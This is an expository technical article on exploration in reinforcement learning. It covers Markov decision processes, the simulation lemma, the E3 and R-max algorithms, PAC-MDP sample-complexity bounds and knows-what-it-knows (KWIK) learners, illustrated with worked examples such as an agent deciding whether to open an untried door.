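# Knows-what-it-knows models in reinforcement learning: optimism, pessimism and asking for help in unfamiliar states

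## How does an agent learn to act in a world whose rules it does not know?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error. An agent, such as a program, a robot or a player of a game, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, finds itself in a new situation and acts again. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out that this differs from supervised learning because the agent sees the result of each action but is not told which action would have been best.

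An agent that does not know the rules of its world nearly always has to act before it has learned them all. A knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learner either makes an accurate prediction or answers "I don't know". An agent built around such a learner can follow a definite rule wherever the learner has no prediction, and depending on the rule it will seek out unfamiliar situations, avoid them or ask for help. The KWIK learner builds on older ideas about what a world is, what a model of it is and what counts as a mistake.

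### States, policies and value

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and two tables. The first table gives T(s′|s,a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The second gives R(s,a), the average reward for taking a in s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An action taken in a particular state is called a state-action pair, and the agent gathers experience of each pair separately. For example, turning left and turning right at the same junction are two pairs, and the agent may learn nothing about the right turn by taking the left.

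A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Comparing policies requires a single number for a stream of rewards that may never end, and the standard device is a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps off counts for about 35 per cent. (One can read γ as an interest rate, or as the probability of surviving another step.) The value of a policy from state s is the total it can expect on these terms:

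Vπ(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

A reward of 1 at every step for ever is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The best value that any policy can reach from s, written V⋆(s), satisfies an equation that ties each state to its successors:

V⋆(s) = maxₐ [R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′)], with the sum running over all next states s′.

An agent that has both tables can start from any guess at V⋆ and repeatedly apply the right-hand side until the values converge, a procedure called value iteration. An agent that knows the rules can therefore compute how to act well.

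An agent without the transition and reward tables can estimate them from experience. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) describes the obvious method. The agent counts how often it has taken action a in state s and how often each next state followed. The ratio of these counts is the estimated transition probability, and the average observed reward is the estimated reward. If 14 of 20 attempts led to the hall, the estimated probability of reaching the hall is 0.7. The agent can then plan in this learned model as though it were the real world. For a state-action pair it has never tried, however, both estimates are undefined because they require dividing zero by zero.

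### An untried door

Suppose an agent is in a room with a job and a closed door, and its discount factor γ is 0.9. The action "work" pays 0.5 and keeps the agent in the room, so working forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The action "open the door" pays 0 and moves the agent through it permanently. Beyond the door is either a better room, which pays 1 at every step, or a pit, which pays 0 at every step. The better room is worth 10 to an agent already inside it, so opening the door to it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Opening the door to the pit is worth 0.

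If the better room has probability p, opening the door has expected value 9p, which exceeds 5 only when p is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. At even odds the expected value is 4.5, so the agent should go on working. Delaying the decision does not help, because working for a while and then opening the door has a value between 5 and 9p. A more patient agent has a slightly lower threshold. For a general γ it is 0.5/γ, which falls towards one half as γ approaches 1.

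Much of the difficulty comes from the agent being unable to leave the pit. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a gentler example, in which a caterpillar hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a sure reward of 21, or take a penalty of 5 to crawl to a neighbouring bush that is the better food source only one time in ten. With a large enough γ the trip is still worth making, because a caterpillar that finds the bush empty can crawl back to the weed and stay there. Likewise, if the agent could step out of the pit on its next move, a bad outcome would be worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 instead of 0, and opening the door would be the better choice at any p above about 19 per cent.

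Where does p come from? No amount of working produces any evidence about it.

### Exploration and exploitation

The agent must balance exploitation, taking the action that currently looks best, against exploration, taking another action to see what it reveals. Kearns and Singh (2002) explain in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that an agent that explores too little may never arrive at the best behaviour, while one that explores too much will not earn a good return in reasonable time.

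An agent that only exploits is called greedy, and a little bad luck can make it settle on the wrong action permanently. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, another gives 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. The agent tries each once. With probability 0.2 × 0.5, or one time in ten, the better action returns 0 and the worse one returns 1. The agent's estimate for the better action is now 0. Its estimate for the worse action can fall towards 0.5 but never reach 0, because the average always includes that first success. The agent therefore repeats the worse action forever and never collects the data that would correct its estimate of the better one.

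Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when this happens in bandits (decision problems with a single state) with finitely many candidate reward functions. It depends on whether there is a decoy, a false hypothesis under which an inferior action looks best and which correctly predicts that action's reward. An agent that adopts the decoy takes that action, sees the reward it expected, and has no reason to reconsider. If a decoy exists, a greedy agent that starts with one sample of each action has some positive probability of never escaping it. If none exists, the problem is so easy that any sensible method succeeds. In the door example, if the better room is really there, "the door leads to the pit" is a decoy, because it makes working look best and correctly predicts that working gives a reward of 0.5.

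The probability of getting stuck can be very small, and the theorem concerns an unlimited future. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) argues that greed can be the better choice over a short run, because exploring agents lose some reward to experiments throughout, whereas a greedy agent loses heavily only on unlucky runs. This argument gets weaker the longer the agent is going to act.

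The simplest remedy is to act greedily most of the time and occasionally pick an action at random. This eventually corrects the error in a bandit, but it works poorly in an MDP, where the unfamiliar region may be many steps away. If reaching it takes ten correct choices in a row between two actions, and a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start, a purely random agent gets there on about one attempt in a thousand. To explore deliberately, the agent must plan a route, which requires a model that is reliable at least as far as the edge of the unfamiliar region.

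### How accurate must a model be?

A result known as the simulation lemma gives the answer. Kearns and Singh introduced it, and Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, state it in a form that shows plainly which errors count. They use a fixed horizon of H steps without discounting, and rewards between 0 and Rmax. Take a policy π and a set of state-action pairs that meets two conditions:

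- On every pair in the set, the model's next-state probabilities are within ε of the true ones. (The measure is variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences.)
- In the real world, π stays inside the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − η.

Then the total reward that the model predicts for π differs from the true expected total by at most

H²εRmax + ηHRmax.

The bound follows from running the policy side by side in the model and in the world. At each step inside the set, the two runs diverge with probability at most ε, so over H steps they diverge with probability at most Hε. The policy leaves the set with probability at most η. Either event can change the total reward by at most HRmax, which gives the bound's two terms. For H = 10, ε = 0.01, η = 0.05 and Rmax = 1, the bound is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while the total reward cannot exceed 11.

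The lemma places no condition on pairs outside the set, so the model may be very wrong about them. This adds error to the prediction for π only in proportion to the chance that π reaches them. A model that covers only "work" is good enough to evaluate the policy of working forever, whatever is behind the door.

The H² makes the bound loose over long horizons. With H = 100 and the same ε, the first term alone is 100, about as much as the agent could earn. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) showed that the discounted version is loose because the standard proof adds newly misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. They instead track the shrinking overlap between the two runs. With γ = 0.9, exact rewards and a fifth of the probability misplaced per step, the old bound is 18, although no value can exceed 10, and the new bound is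 6.4. They also give a pair of two-state worlds that attains the new bound, so it can't be improved without extra assumptions.

Lobel and Parr also note that when an agent runs the policy that is best in its model, its loss in the world is at most the sum of two prediction errors, one for that policy and one for the truly best policy. Acting greedily reduces the first error because the agent gathers data wherever its policy goes. The second can remain large because the truly best policy may run through state-action pairs that the agent never visits.

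### Known and unknown states

Kearns and Singh turned this into an algorithm, E3, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit. Earlier guarantees for general MDPs had promised good behaviour only in the limit of infinite experience, or had relied on a "reset" button that returned the agent to its start. E3 needs neither, and its central device is a split of the world into known and unknown states. A state is known once the agent has tried every action there often enough for the estimates to meet the accuracy that the simulation lemma demands. (Later algorithms mostly apply the test to single state-action pairs, and "known" has that sense from here on.)

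In an unknown state, E3 takes the action it has tried least often there, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. In a known state, it plans by building a model that contains the known states plus one extra state, which represents everything unknown and has no exit. It solves this model twice, with different rewards. For the exploitation plan, known states have their estimated rewards and the extra state has none. For the exploration plan, only the extra state gives a reward, so the best policy is the one most likely to reach an unknown state within the horizon.

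At least one of the two plans must be good. Suppose the best policy in the real world earns α more than any policy that stays among known states. The extra reward must come from runs that leave those states, and no run can earn more than some maximum G, so the best policy leaves with probability at least α/G. If α is 1 and G is 10, the exploration plan reaches an unknown state at least one time in ten, up to the model's small errors. Each arrival adds data on an unknown state, and a state becomes known after a fixed number of visits, so exploration ends after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. It often ends sooner, as the agent may find a near-optimal plan while much of the world is still unknown.

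### Counting the poor steps

E3 guarantees only that, after polynomially many steps, the agent will have a near-optimal policy from the state it has then reached, at which point E3 halts. Kearns and Singh chose this guarantee because discounting weighs early rewards most heavily, so an agent that acts badly for its first hundred steps can never make up the loss.

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the halt and counted instead. At each time t, compare the value of the agent's own future behaviour, learning included, with the best value available from its current state sₜ. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of time steps at which the agent falls short by more than ε:

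V(agent at time t) < V⋆(sₜ) − ε.

This ε measures lost value, whereas the simulation lemma's ε measured error in the model. Kakade proved that a variant of R-max keeps this number below a fixed limit however long the algorithm runs. R-max is a successor of E3 that merges E3's two plans into one by crediting unknown states with the highest possible reward. Strehl and colleagues call an algorithm PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes", if with probability at least 1 − δ its sample complexity is below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The definition is still in use; *EUBRL* (2025), for instance, adopts it for a new Bayesian algorithm.

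Regret, another measure of learning, adds up all the reward lost compared with optimal play from the start. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys a second kind of PAC guarantee, which concerns the policy an agent delivers after a set number of practice episodes. For finite worlds with S states, A actions and horizon H, theorists have established that the number needed is about SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Steier recommends fixed-confidence guarantees for cases such as clinical trials, where mistakes can do serious harm. PAC-MDP calls for caution in such cases because, as Strehl and colleagues explain, it limits how many poor steps the agent takes but not when they come or how bad they are.

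If the door leads to the better room, an agent that works forever earns 5 when it could have earned 9, so for any ε below 4 every step is poor and the count grows without end. A PAC-MDP agent must therefore open the door eventually. Until then, its experience is the same as in the world with the pit, so it will open the door there too, however low p may be. With ε = 1, falling into the pit adds at most 16 poor steps to Kakade's count. These are the step on which the agent opens the door and up to 15 working steps before it, when the coming loss already lowers the value of its future behaviour by more than 1. The count then stops growing, because the pit is a trap, a state from which no later behaviour can recover the lost value, and every policy inside it is optimal.

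## How does R-max explore by assuming the best about what it has not tried?

An agent with a PAC-MDP guarantee needs a rule that makes it try unfamiliar actions sooner or later. E3 chooses between two plans. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) showed in *R-max* that one plan is enough if the agent plans as though everything it has not yet learned gave the highest possible reward. The algorithm is named after that reward, Rmax. Researchers had used this kind of optimism for years because it often worked, and Brafman and Tennenholtz justified it formally.

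### One plan in a partly fictitious world

Brafman and Tennenholtz developed R-max for two-player games, in which an opponent also affects what happens next. The steps below are for an MDP, the case where the opponent has only one move. The designer supplies the number of states N, the number of actions k, an upper bound Rmax on the reward per step, and a planning horizon T.

1. The agent sets up a model containing the N real states and one fictitious state, G₀. In this model every action in every state pays Rmax and leads to G₀ with certainty. G₀ itself pays Rmax at every step and has no exit.
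2. The agent marks every state-action pair as unknown and sets a visit counter for each pair to zero.
3. It computes the policy that earns the most over the next T steps in the model, and follows it.
4. After each action it records the reward and the next state, and adds one to that pair's counter.
5. When a counter reaches a threshold, K1, the agent marks the pair as known and replaces the certain move to G₀ with the frequencies it has observed.
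6. It then plans again with the corrected model. If no pair becomes known within T steps, it plans again anyway from wherever it is.

Strehl and colleagues analysed a version for discounted rewards. It needs no explicit fictitious state, because payments of Rmax for ever are worth Rmax/(1 − γ). The agent always takes the action with the highest Q(s,a), where

Q(s,a) = Rmax/(1 − γ) if it has tried a in s fewer than m times, and

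Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) otherwise.

Here R̂ and T̂ are the average reward and next-state frequencies from the first m tries of a state-action pair, and m corresponds to K1. This version ignores later tries, so it needs to replan at most once for each pair.

### The door under R-max

In the earlier example of the room with the job and the closed door, with Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.9, both actions initially look worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by working. Nothing changes until it has worked m times. Then "work" becomes known, and the model correctly predicts that it pays 0.5 and leaves the agent in the room. The unknown door still looks worth 10, so working once more before opening it looks worth only 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, and the agent opens the door.

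Both figures are far from the true values. Working forever is worth 5, and the door is worth 9 or 0 depending on what is behind it. The calculation doesn't use the probability p of the better room, so an R-max agent opens the door whether p is one in a million or one half.

R-max can even value an untried action at more than it could possibly be worth. If the job paid 0.95, staying would be worth 9.5, and opening the door could be worth at most 9 because that step pays nothing. The agent would still leave, because it would value working at 9.95 and the untried door at 10. Strehl and colleagues let the designer replace Rmax/(1 − γ) with an upper bound U(s,a) for each state-action pair, called an "admissible heuristic". With U = 9 for the door, the agent keeps the job if it pays 0.95 and leaves if it pays 0.5. They also show that, with high probability, the agent never tries a pair whose upper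 bound is more than ε below the best value available in that state.

Setting Rmax too low can make the agent explore too little. If Rmax is 0.4, the door looks worth only 4, so the agent works forever instead of trying it. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest raising the estimate of Rmax whenever the agent sees a reward at least as large as the current estimate. This would solve the problem here, since the job's reward is 0.5, but they say the idea still needs a rigorous justification.

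R-max can also leave some states unknown forever. Suppose the door is at the end of a corridor where each step gives no reward. From six steps away, the door looks worth 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.3, so the agent sets off. From seven steps away, it looks worth 4.8, less than the 5 from working, so the agent stays where it is. It loses nothing by staying, because no room behind a door that far away could be worth more than 4.8 to it.

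### Either it earns or it learns

The agent never makes a separate decision to explore. It takes the action with the highest value in its model, and if the best plan in the model runs through an unknown pair, the agent explores by following it. Brafman and Tennenholtz needed this because their games have opponents. An opponent may steer an agent that commits to an exploration plan away from anything new. If this happens to an R-max agent, it stays among known pairs, where its model is accurate, so it collects the reward its plan predicted.

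The central lemma makes this precise. Let Opt be the best average reward per step that any policy can earn over T steps in the real world, and choose a tolerance α. Then at least one of two things is true of the R-max policy:

- it earns more than Opt − α in the real world, or
- it reaches an unknown pair within T steps with probability at least α/Rmax.

The proof compares the real world M with a world M′ that is identical on the known pairs and sends every unknown pair to G₀ with reward Rmax. The R-max policy is the best policy for M′. It earns at least Opt there, because changing M into M′ can only raise rewards, so even the policy that is best in M would earn at least Opt in M′. Now run the R-max policy in both worlds. As long as it stays among known pairs the two runs are the same, and they pay the same. They can differ only if the policy reaches an unknown pair, which happens with some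 probability p, and then the average rewards differ by at most Rmax. The policy therefore earns at least Opt − p × Rmax in the real world. If it falls short of Opt by α or more, p must be at least α/Rmax. (The agent's estimates for known pairs are slightly off, and the simulation lemma turns that into a small extra loss.)

There are Nk state-action pairs, and the agent can visit each one at most K1 times while it is unknown. With 10 states, 2 actions and an illustrative threshold of 100, the agent can visit unknown pairs at most 2,000 times. If Rmax = 1 and α = 0.1, every poor run of T steps has at least a one-in-ten chance of producing such a visit, so the expected number of poor runs is at most 20,000, or 200,000 steps when T = 10. Once the agent has nothing left to learn that would matter, its runs are near-optimal.

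Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward comes within 2ε of the best achievable by policies whose average reward settles to within ε of its long-run level in T steps. The number of steps the agent needs is polynomial in N, k, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. Poor runs at the start stop mattering because the agent can follow them with enough good runs to bring up the average. Brafman and Tennenholtz think the result is mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other.

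Dilution fails under discounting, so Strehl and colleagues count poor steps in Kakade's sense. They prove a general theorem for any agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate. The agent's values must be optimistic, meaning at most ε below the true best values. They must also be accurate for the policy it is following, in a world that is correct on known pairs and takes the agent's own estimates on the rest. If ζ is the most times that the agent can visit an unknown pair or revise an estimate, and Vmax is the largest possible value, the number of poor steps is at most about

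Vmax × ζ / (ε(1 − γ)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. For R-max, ζ is m times the number of pairs.

### How many visits make a pair known?

Brafman and Tennenholtz give the threshold explicitly:

K1 = max(⌈(4NTRmax/ε)³⌉, ⌈−6 ln³(δ/(6Nk²))⌉) + 1.

For 10 states, two actions, T = 10, Rmax = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first term is (4 × 10 × 10/0.1)³ = 4,000³, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰. The second term is below 4,000, so it makes no difference. An agent that took a million steps a second would need about 18 hours for a single state-action pair and about 15 days for all twenty.

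The required number of visits is this large partly because of the method of proof. The agent has to know each transition probability to within ε/(2NTRmax), here 0.0005. The error of an observed frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, but the proof uses a cruder guarantee in which it shrinks with the cube root. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) would bring the figure down to roughly 16 million visits, which is 4,000 times fewer but still too many to be a usable setting. The formula is useful for showing how the required experience grows. In the proof, doubling the number of states multiplies K1 by eight, and no term is exponential. Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote that they had little intuition about how R-max would perform in practice, and that a polynomial guarantee was unlikely to be much use in realistic environments with very many states. People who run R-max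 choose the threshold by trial and error.

### Comparing the bounds

Several algorithms share R-max's optimism but differ in how they reduce it as data accumulates. MBIE (model-based interval estimation) uses all its data from the first try onward and adds a bonus to each pair's estimated value. In the simpler variant, the bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of tries and β is a constant the designer sets, so a pair tried 100 times gets a tenth of the bonus of a pair tried once. Delayed Q-learning keeps no model. It stores one optimistic value per pair, waits for m tries, and then lowers the value to the average of the estimates from those tries if the drop is large enough.

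*Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2018) lists the main bounds on the number of poor steps in one notation. The table adds later results from the papers discussed below it. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the bounds omit constants and logarithms. The last column uses S = 10, A = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible value.

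| Algorithm | Poor steps, at most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 2 × 10⁸ |
| MBIE | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 2 × 10⁹ |
| MorMax | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁶) | 2 × 10⁷ |
| UCRL variant, at most two next states per pair | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) | 2 × 10⁴ |
| **Lower bound for any algorithm** | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) | 2 × 10⁴ |

For years, Delayed Q-learning had a bound that grew more slowly with the number of states than the bounds of algorithms that build a full model, which was odd because it discards most of its data. In the example, its bound is the smaller one when there are more than 100 states. The S² in R-max's bound comes from estimating a full distribution over next states for each state-action pair, which takes a number of tries proportional to S. But planning needs only the expected value of the next state, and the number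 of tries needed to estimate that single number hardly depends on S.

The agent computes its values from the same tries, so chance errors in the sample can line up with the values, and a proof has to guard against every set of values that might result. Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, avoided this problem with MorMax, a modified R-max that keeps collecting fresh batches of m tries after a pair becomes known. It can test each batch against values fixed before the batch began, and it adopts the new estimate only if this does not raise the pair's value. Values can fall only so many times before they reach zero, so the number of revisions is limited and the extra factor of S disappears.

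Strehl and colleagues had proved that no algorithm can do better than about SA/ε², a bound that does not depend on γ. Lattimore and Hutter's *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) raised this lower bound to the one in the table and matched it, up to logarithms, with a variant of UCRL. UCRL keeps a set of plausible models and plans with the most favourable one. Much of the gain comes from accounting for variance. An event that happens 95 per cent of the time has a variance of about 0.05 per try, against 0.25 for a fair coin, so estimating its frequency takes fewer tries. The bounds match if each action has at most two possible next states. Without that assumption, the upper bound has an extra factor of S, which Lattimore and Hutter thought was probably unnecessary.

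More recent work has closed the gaps most completely where exploring is easier. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) study a learner with a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample for any state-action pair, so the learner never has to travel to an unfamiliar state. They show that planning in the estimated model needs SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) × log(SA/δ) samples, and that no method that fixes its sample sizes in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With their explicit constant and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 12 million samples per pair in the example. Although they describe the sample complexity of exploration as a related but different problem, their rate matches the one in the last row of the table, which suggests that having to travel to unfamiliar states need not change the order of growth.

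For tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) matched the lower bound on regret for any number of episodes. Earlier algorithms had matched it only after a long initial period. For a single unbroken run with discounting, R-max's setting, *EUBRL* has a PAC-MDP proof that covers the full range of ε. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still uses the fictitious state, combining artificial transitions to a state of maximal return with bonuses like those of MBIE.

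### R-max in experiments

Two small worlds have served as the usual tests. In RiverSwim an agent in a river of six positions can drift down to a reward of 5 per step or swim up, with a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt, to a reward of 10,000. SixArms has a central state with six levers, each leading with some probability to its own payoff state. The probabilities run from 1 down to 0.01 and the payoffs from 50 up to 6,000. Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *The many faces of optimism*, report the total reward over 5,000 steps, averaged over 1,000 runs, with each algorithm's settings tuned:

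| Algorithm | RiverSwim (millions) | SixArms (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| E3 | 3.020 | 1.623 |
| R-max | 3.014 | 2.819 |
| MBIE | 3.168 | 9.205 |
| OIM | 3.201 | 10.007 |

OIM, introduced in the paper that reports this comparison, has the same fictitious state as R-max but updates its model after every visit. The algorithms earn about the same on RiverSwim, but on SixArms R-max earns less than a third as much as MBIE or OIM.

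The threshold m explains much of this. The lever with the best payoff works about once in a hundred pulls. If m is 20, there is an 82 per cent chance that all 20 pulls fail, and R-max then permanently marks the lever as known and as leading nowhere. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, m must be about 300. But with seven states and six actions in each, trying every state-action pair 300 times would take more than twice the 5,000 steps available.

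In *V-MAX*, Rao and Whiteson (2012) trace the weakness to R-max's early behaviour, which they describe as random. Suppose a single state has two actions, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives Rmax. The discounted version of R-max ignores its observations of an action until it has tried that action m times, so until then it has no basis for choosing between the two. After n tries of a state-action pair, V-MAX assumes only that the remaining m − n tries will go perfectly. It weights the estimate from the first n tries by n/m and the maximal value by 1 − n/m, so after one try of the worthless action it prefers the other. Rao and Whiteson prove the same bound on the number of poor steps for V-MAX as for R-max.

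They ran R-max, V-MAX, MBIE and MorMax 1,000 times each, for 25,000 steps per run. On SixArms, V-MAX earned far more than R-max and about as much as MBIE. The second world, Anchor, is a row of four states with a reward of 100 at the far end and smaller rewards on the way. There V-MAX beat the other three, and R-max and MorMax spent long periods collecting 40 or 60 per step. MorMax has the strongest bound of the four but did worst on SixArms. It keeps drawing new batches of samples, and a single batch with no success on the lever that rarely gives a reward can mislead it. It therefore needs a larger m, which makes it explore for too long.

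Strong bounds have not always meant good performance elsewhere either. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) tested MVP, an optimistic algorithm for episodic problems, on a five-state version of RiverSwim. The rate at which MVP lost reward had not slowed by the end of the test, though there were only four runs.

Optimism still works much better than exploring at random. Oh and Iyengar tested agents on a chain of 50 states with a reward of 1 at the far end, a reward of 0.001 at the near end, and a one-in-five chance that any move goes the wrong way. Over 10,000 steps, ordinary Q-learning with occasional random actions collected a total reward of about 3. Delayed Q-learning collected 532, and a version with Oh and Iyengar's longer-sighted exploration bonus collected 5,581.

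Tempering the optimism also makes the agent open the door sooner. An R-max agent that breaks ties in favour of working stays in the room for m steps. Under V-MAX, n steps of work lower the apparent value of working to 10 − 0.5n/m, which is below 10 after the first step, so the agent opens the door on its second step. If the door leads to the better room, the agent gains up to m − 1 steps of higher pay, and if it leads to the pit, the agent loses its job that much sooner.

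## What does it mean for a learner to know what it knows?

R-max counts a state-action pair as known after m tries, whatever the agent has learned elsewhere. This is wasteful when one experience carries information about another. For example, a customer who has posted parcels of one, two and five kilos can work out the price of a four-kilo parcel without posting it. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out what a learner must guarantee to replace R-max's counters. Every prediction it makes must be accurate, and it may decline to predict, by answering "I don't know" (written ⊥), only a limited number of times.

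### An agent that never finds the cheapest path

Li and colleagues introduce the idea with a route-finding task. Three paths lead from a start to a finish. Each edge has a cost vector of three numbers, which the agent can see in advance. The cost of crossing an edge is the dot product of its vector with a fixed weight vector w, found by multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding the results. The agent does not know w, which is [1, 2, 0]. It walks one path per episode and observes the cost of every edge it crosses.

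| Path | Edges | True cost | Cost if w were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four [1,1,1], two [0,0,1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | four [1,1,1], one [1,0,0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | four [1,1,1], one [0,1,1], one [0,0,0] | 14 | 14 |

(The paper at first gives the bottom path's cost as 15, but the edges add up to 14, the figure it derives later.)

The agent has no data at first, so it takes the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It learns that [1,1,1] costs 3 and [1,0,0] costs 1. Every weight vector of the form [1, a, 2 − a] fits these two facts. Least-squares regression, the standard method of fitting weights to data, doesn't single out one of them, and the usual convention is to take the shortest, which is [1, 1, 1]. With those weights the top path appears to cost 14, so the agent takes the middle path again. The costs it observes match its predictions, so it never revises its estimate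 and keeps taking a path that costs 13 when it could take one that costs 12, just as a greedy agent in a bandit problem can get stuck on a worse option.

A learner that knows what it knows predicts a cost only when the data determine it. The vector [0,1,1] equals [1,1,1] − [1,0,0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 for any w that fits the data. The vector [0,0,0] has cost 0. The bottom path therefore costs 14, and the agent can rule it out without trying it. But no linear combination of the observed vectors gives [0,0,1], whose cost is 2 − a for an unknown a, so the learner answers ⊥ ("I don't know").

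The agent then optimistically assumes that the unknown edges cost 0. This makes the top path appear to cost 12, so the agent tries it, finds that [0,0,1] does cost 0, and can solve for all three weights. If the true weights had been [1, 0, 2], the top path would have cost 16, which is 3 more than the middle path, and the agent would have gone back to the middle path for good after one episode. In general, each episode either follows a lowest-cost path or reveals the cost of a vector that could not be worked out from earlier episodes. With vectors of length d, the agent can make at most d such discoveries.

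### The KWIK protocol

The formal version covers only prediction, not actions. A hypothesis class H is a set of functions from inputs to outputs, such as all the linear cost functions in the example. A run goes as follows.

1. The learner and the environment both know H, the accuracy ε and the failure probability δ.
2. The environment picks a target function h⋆ from H, which the learner does not see.
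3. At each step, the environment picks an input x. It may pick the most awkward one available, so the guarantee has to hold against an adversary.
4. The learner answers with a prediction or with ⊥.
5. A prediction must be within ε of the correct output h⋆(x). One worse prediction makes the whole run a failure.
6. After ⊥, and only then, the learner observes the output, possibly with noise. If the output is a coin's probability of heads, for example, the learner sees the result of one flip.

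A KWIK learner must keep the probability of a failed run below δ and the number of ⊥ answers below a limit B(ε, δ), called the KWIK bound. Ideally, B is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the quantities that describe the size of H.

The accuracy requirement is strict because the learner gets no feedback on the predictions it makes (step 6), so nothing in the protocol would correct a wrong one.

The protocol guarantees accuracy only if h⋆ is in H. Suppose the [0,1,1] edge in the example has a toll and costs 5, so that costs are no longer linear. After one trip along the middle path, the learner would still predict 2 for that edge. It can tell when its remaining hypotheses disagree, but it may have no sign that all of them are wrong. The limit on ⊥ must hold even then, so the learner cannot keep answering ⊥ for ever. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate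 reinforcement learning*, call the assumption that h⋆ is in H a major limitation and relax it.

### Some basic learners

Memorisation is the simplest KWIK learner. It answers ⊥ to each new input, stores the output and repeats it when the input comes back. If there is no noise, it answers ⊥ at most once per input, so its KWIK bound is the number of distinct inputs.

In enumeration, the learner keeps a list of every hypothesis in the class that is consistent with what it has seen. If they all give the same output for an input, it predicts that output. Otherwise it answers ⊥, sees the correct output, and removes the hypotheses that got it wrong. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis and the true one always stays, so the number of ⊥ answers is at most the size of the class minus one.

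Li and colleagues compare memorisation and enumeration using a bar with n regular customers. One customer, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there and another, the peacemaker, is not. The learner has to predict from the list of those present whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars, memorisation may need 1,024 ⊥ ("I don't know") answers, one for each possible group. Enumeration has only 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so it needs at most 89 ⊥ answers. It often needs far fewer. For example, if four of the ten are present and a fight breaks out, the instigator must be among those four and the peacemaker among the other six, which leaves 24 pairs.

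Neither method works for an infinite class, but a learner can sometimes use geometry instead. Suppose the output is the distance from the input to some unknown point in a plane. After one ⊥, the learner knows that the point lies on a circle around the first input. After a second, only the two points where the circles cross remain possible. The learner can already predict the distance from any input on the line through the first two inputs, because both candidates are equally far from every point on that line. The first input off the line causes a third and final ⊥. If an adversary keeps choosing inputs on the line, the learner keeps predicting correctly and needs no more data.

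Noise makes learning slower, since one observation no longer settles an output. To estimate the probability p that a coin lands heads, the learner answers ⊥ to the first T requests, watches T flips and then predicts the observed frequency. Hoeffding's inequality shows that

T = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

flips are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 50 × ln 40 = 184.4, so 185 flips. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number to 738, while cutting δ fifty-fold to 0.001 raises it only to 381.

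Without noise, the learner answers ⊥ at most d times when learning the linear costs in the navigation example. With noise, checking whether a new vector is a combination of old ones is not enough, because errors in the old observations carry over to the prediction. An algorithm by Strehl and Littman uses the least-squares estimate only when enough earlier samples are close to the new input and those samples suit a least-squares fit. Its KWIK bound grows as d³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) gives a later algorithm for the same problem that needs less computation.

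The bound is this large partly because the adversary can react to the learner. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, notes that a bound of about d/ε² is possible if the environment must fix all the inputs in advance. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 instead of 10 million. An exploring agent cannot rely on the smaller bound, because what it has learned affects where it goes next.

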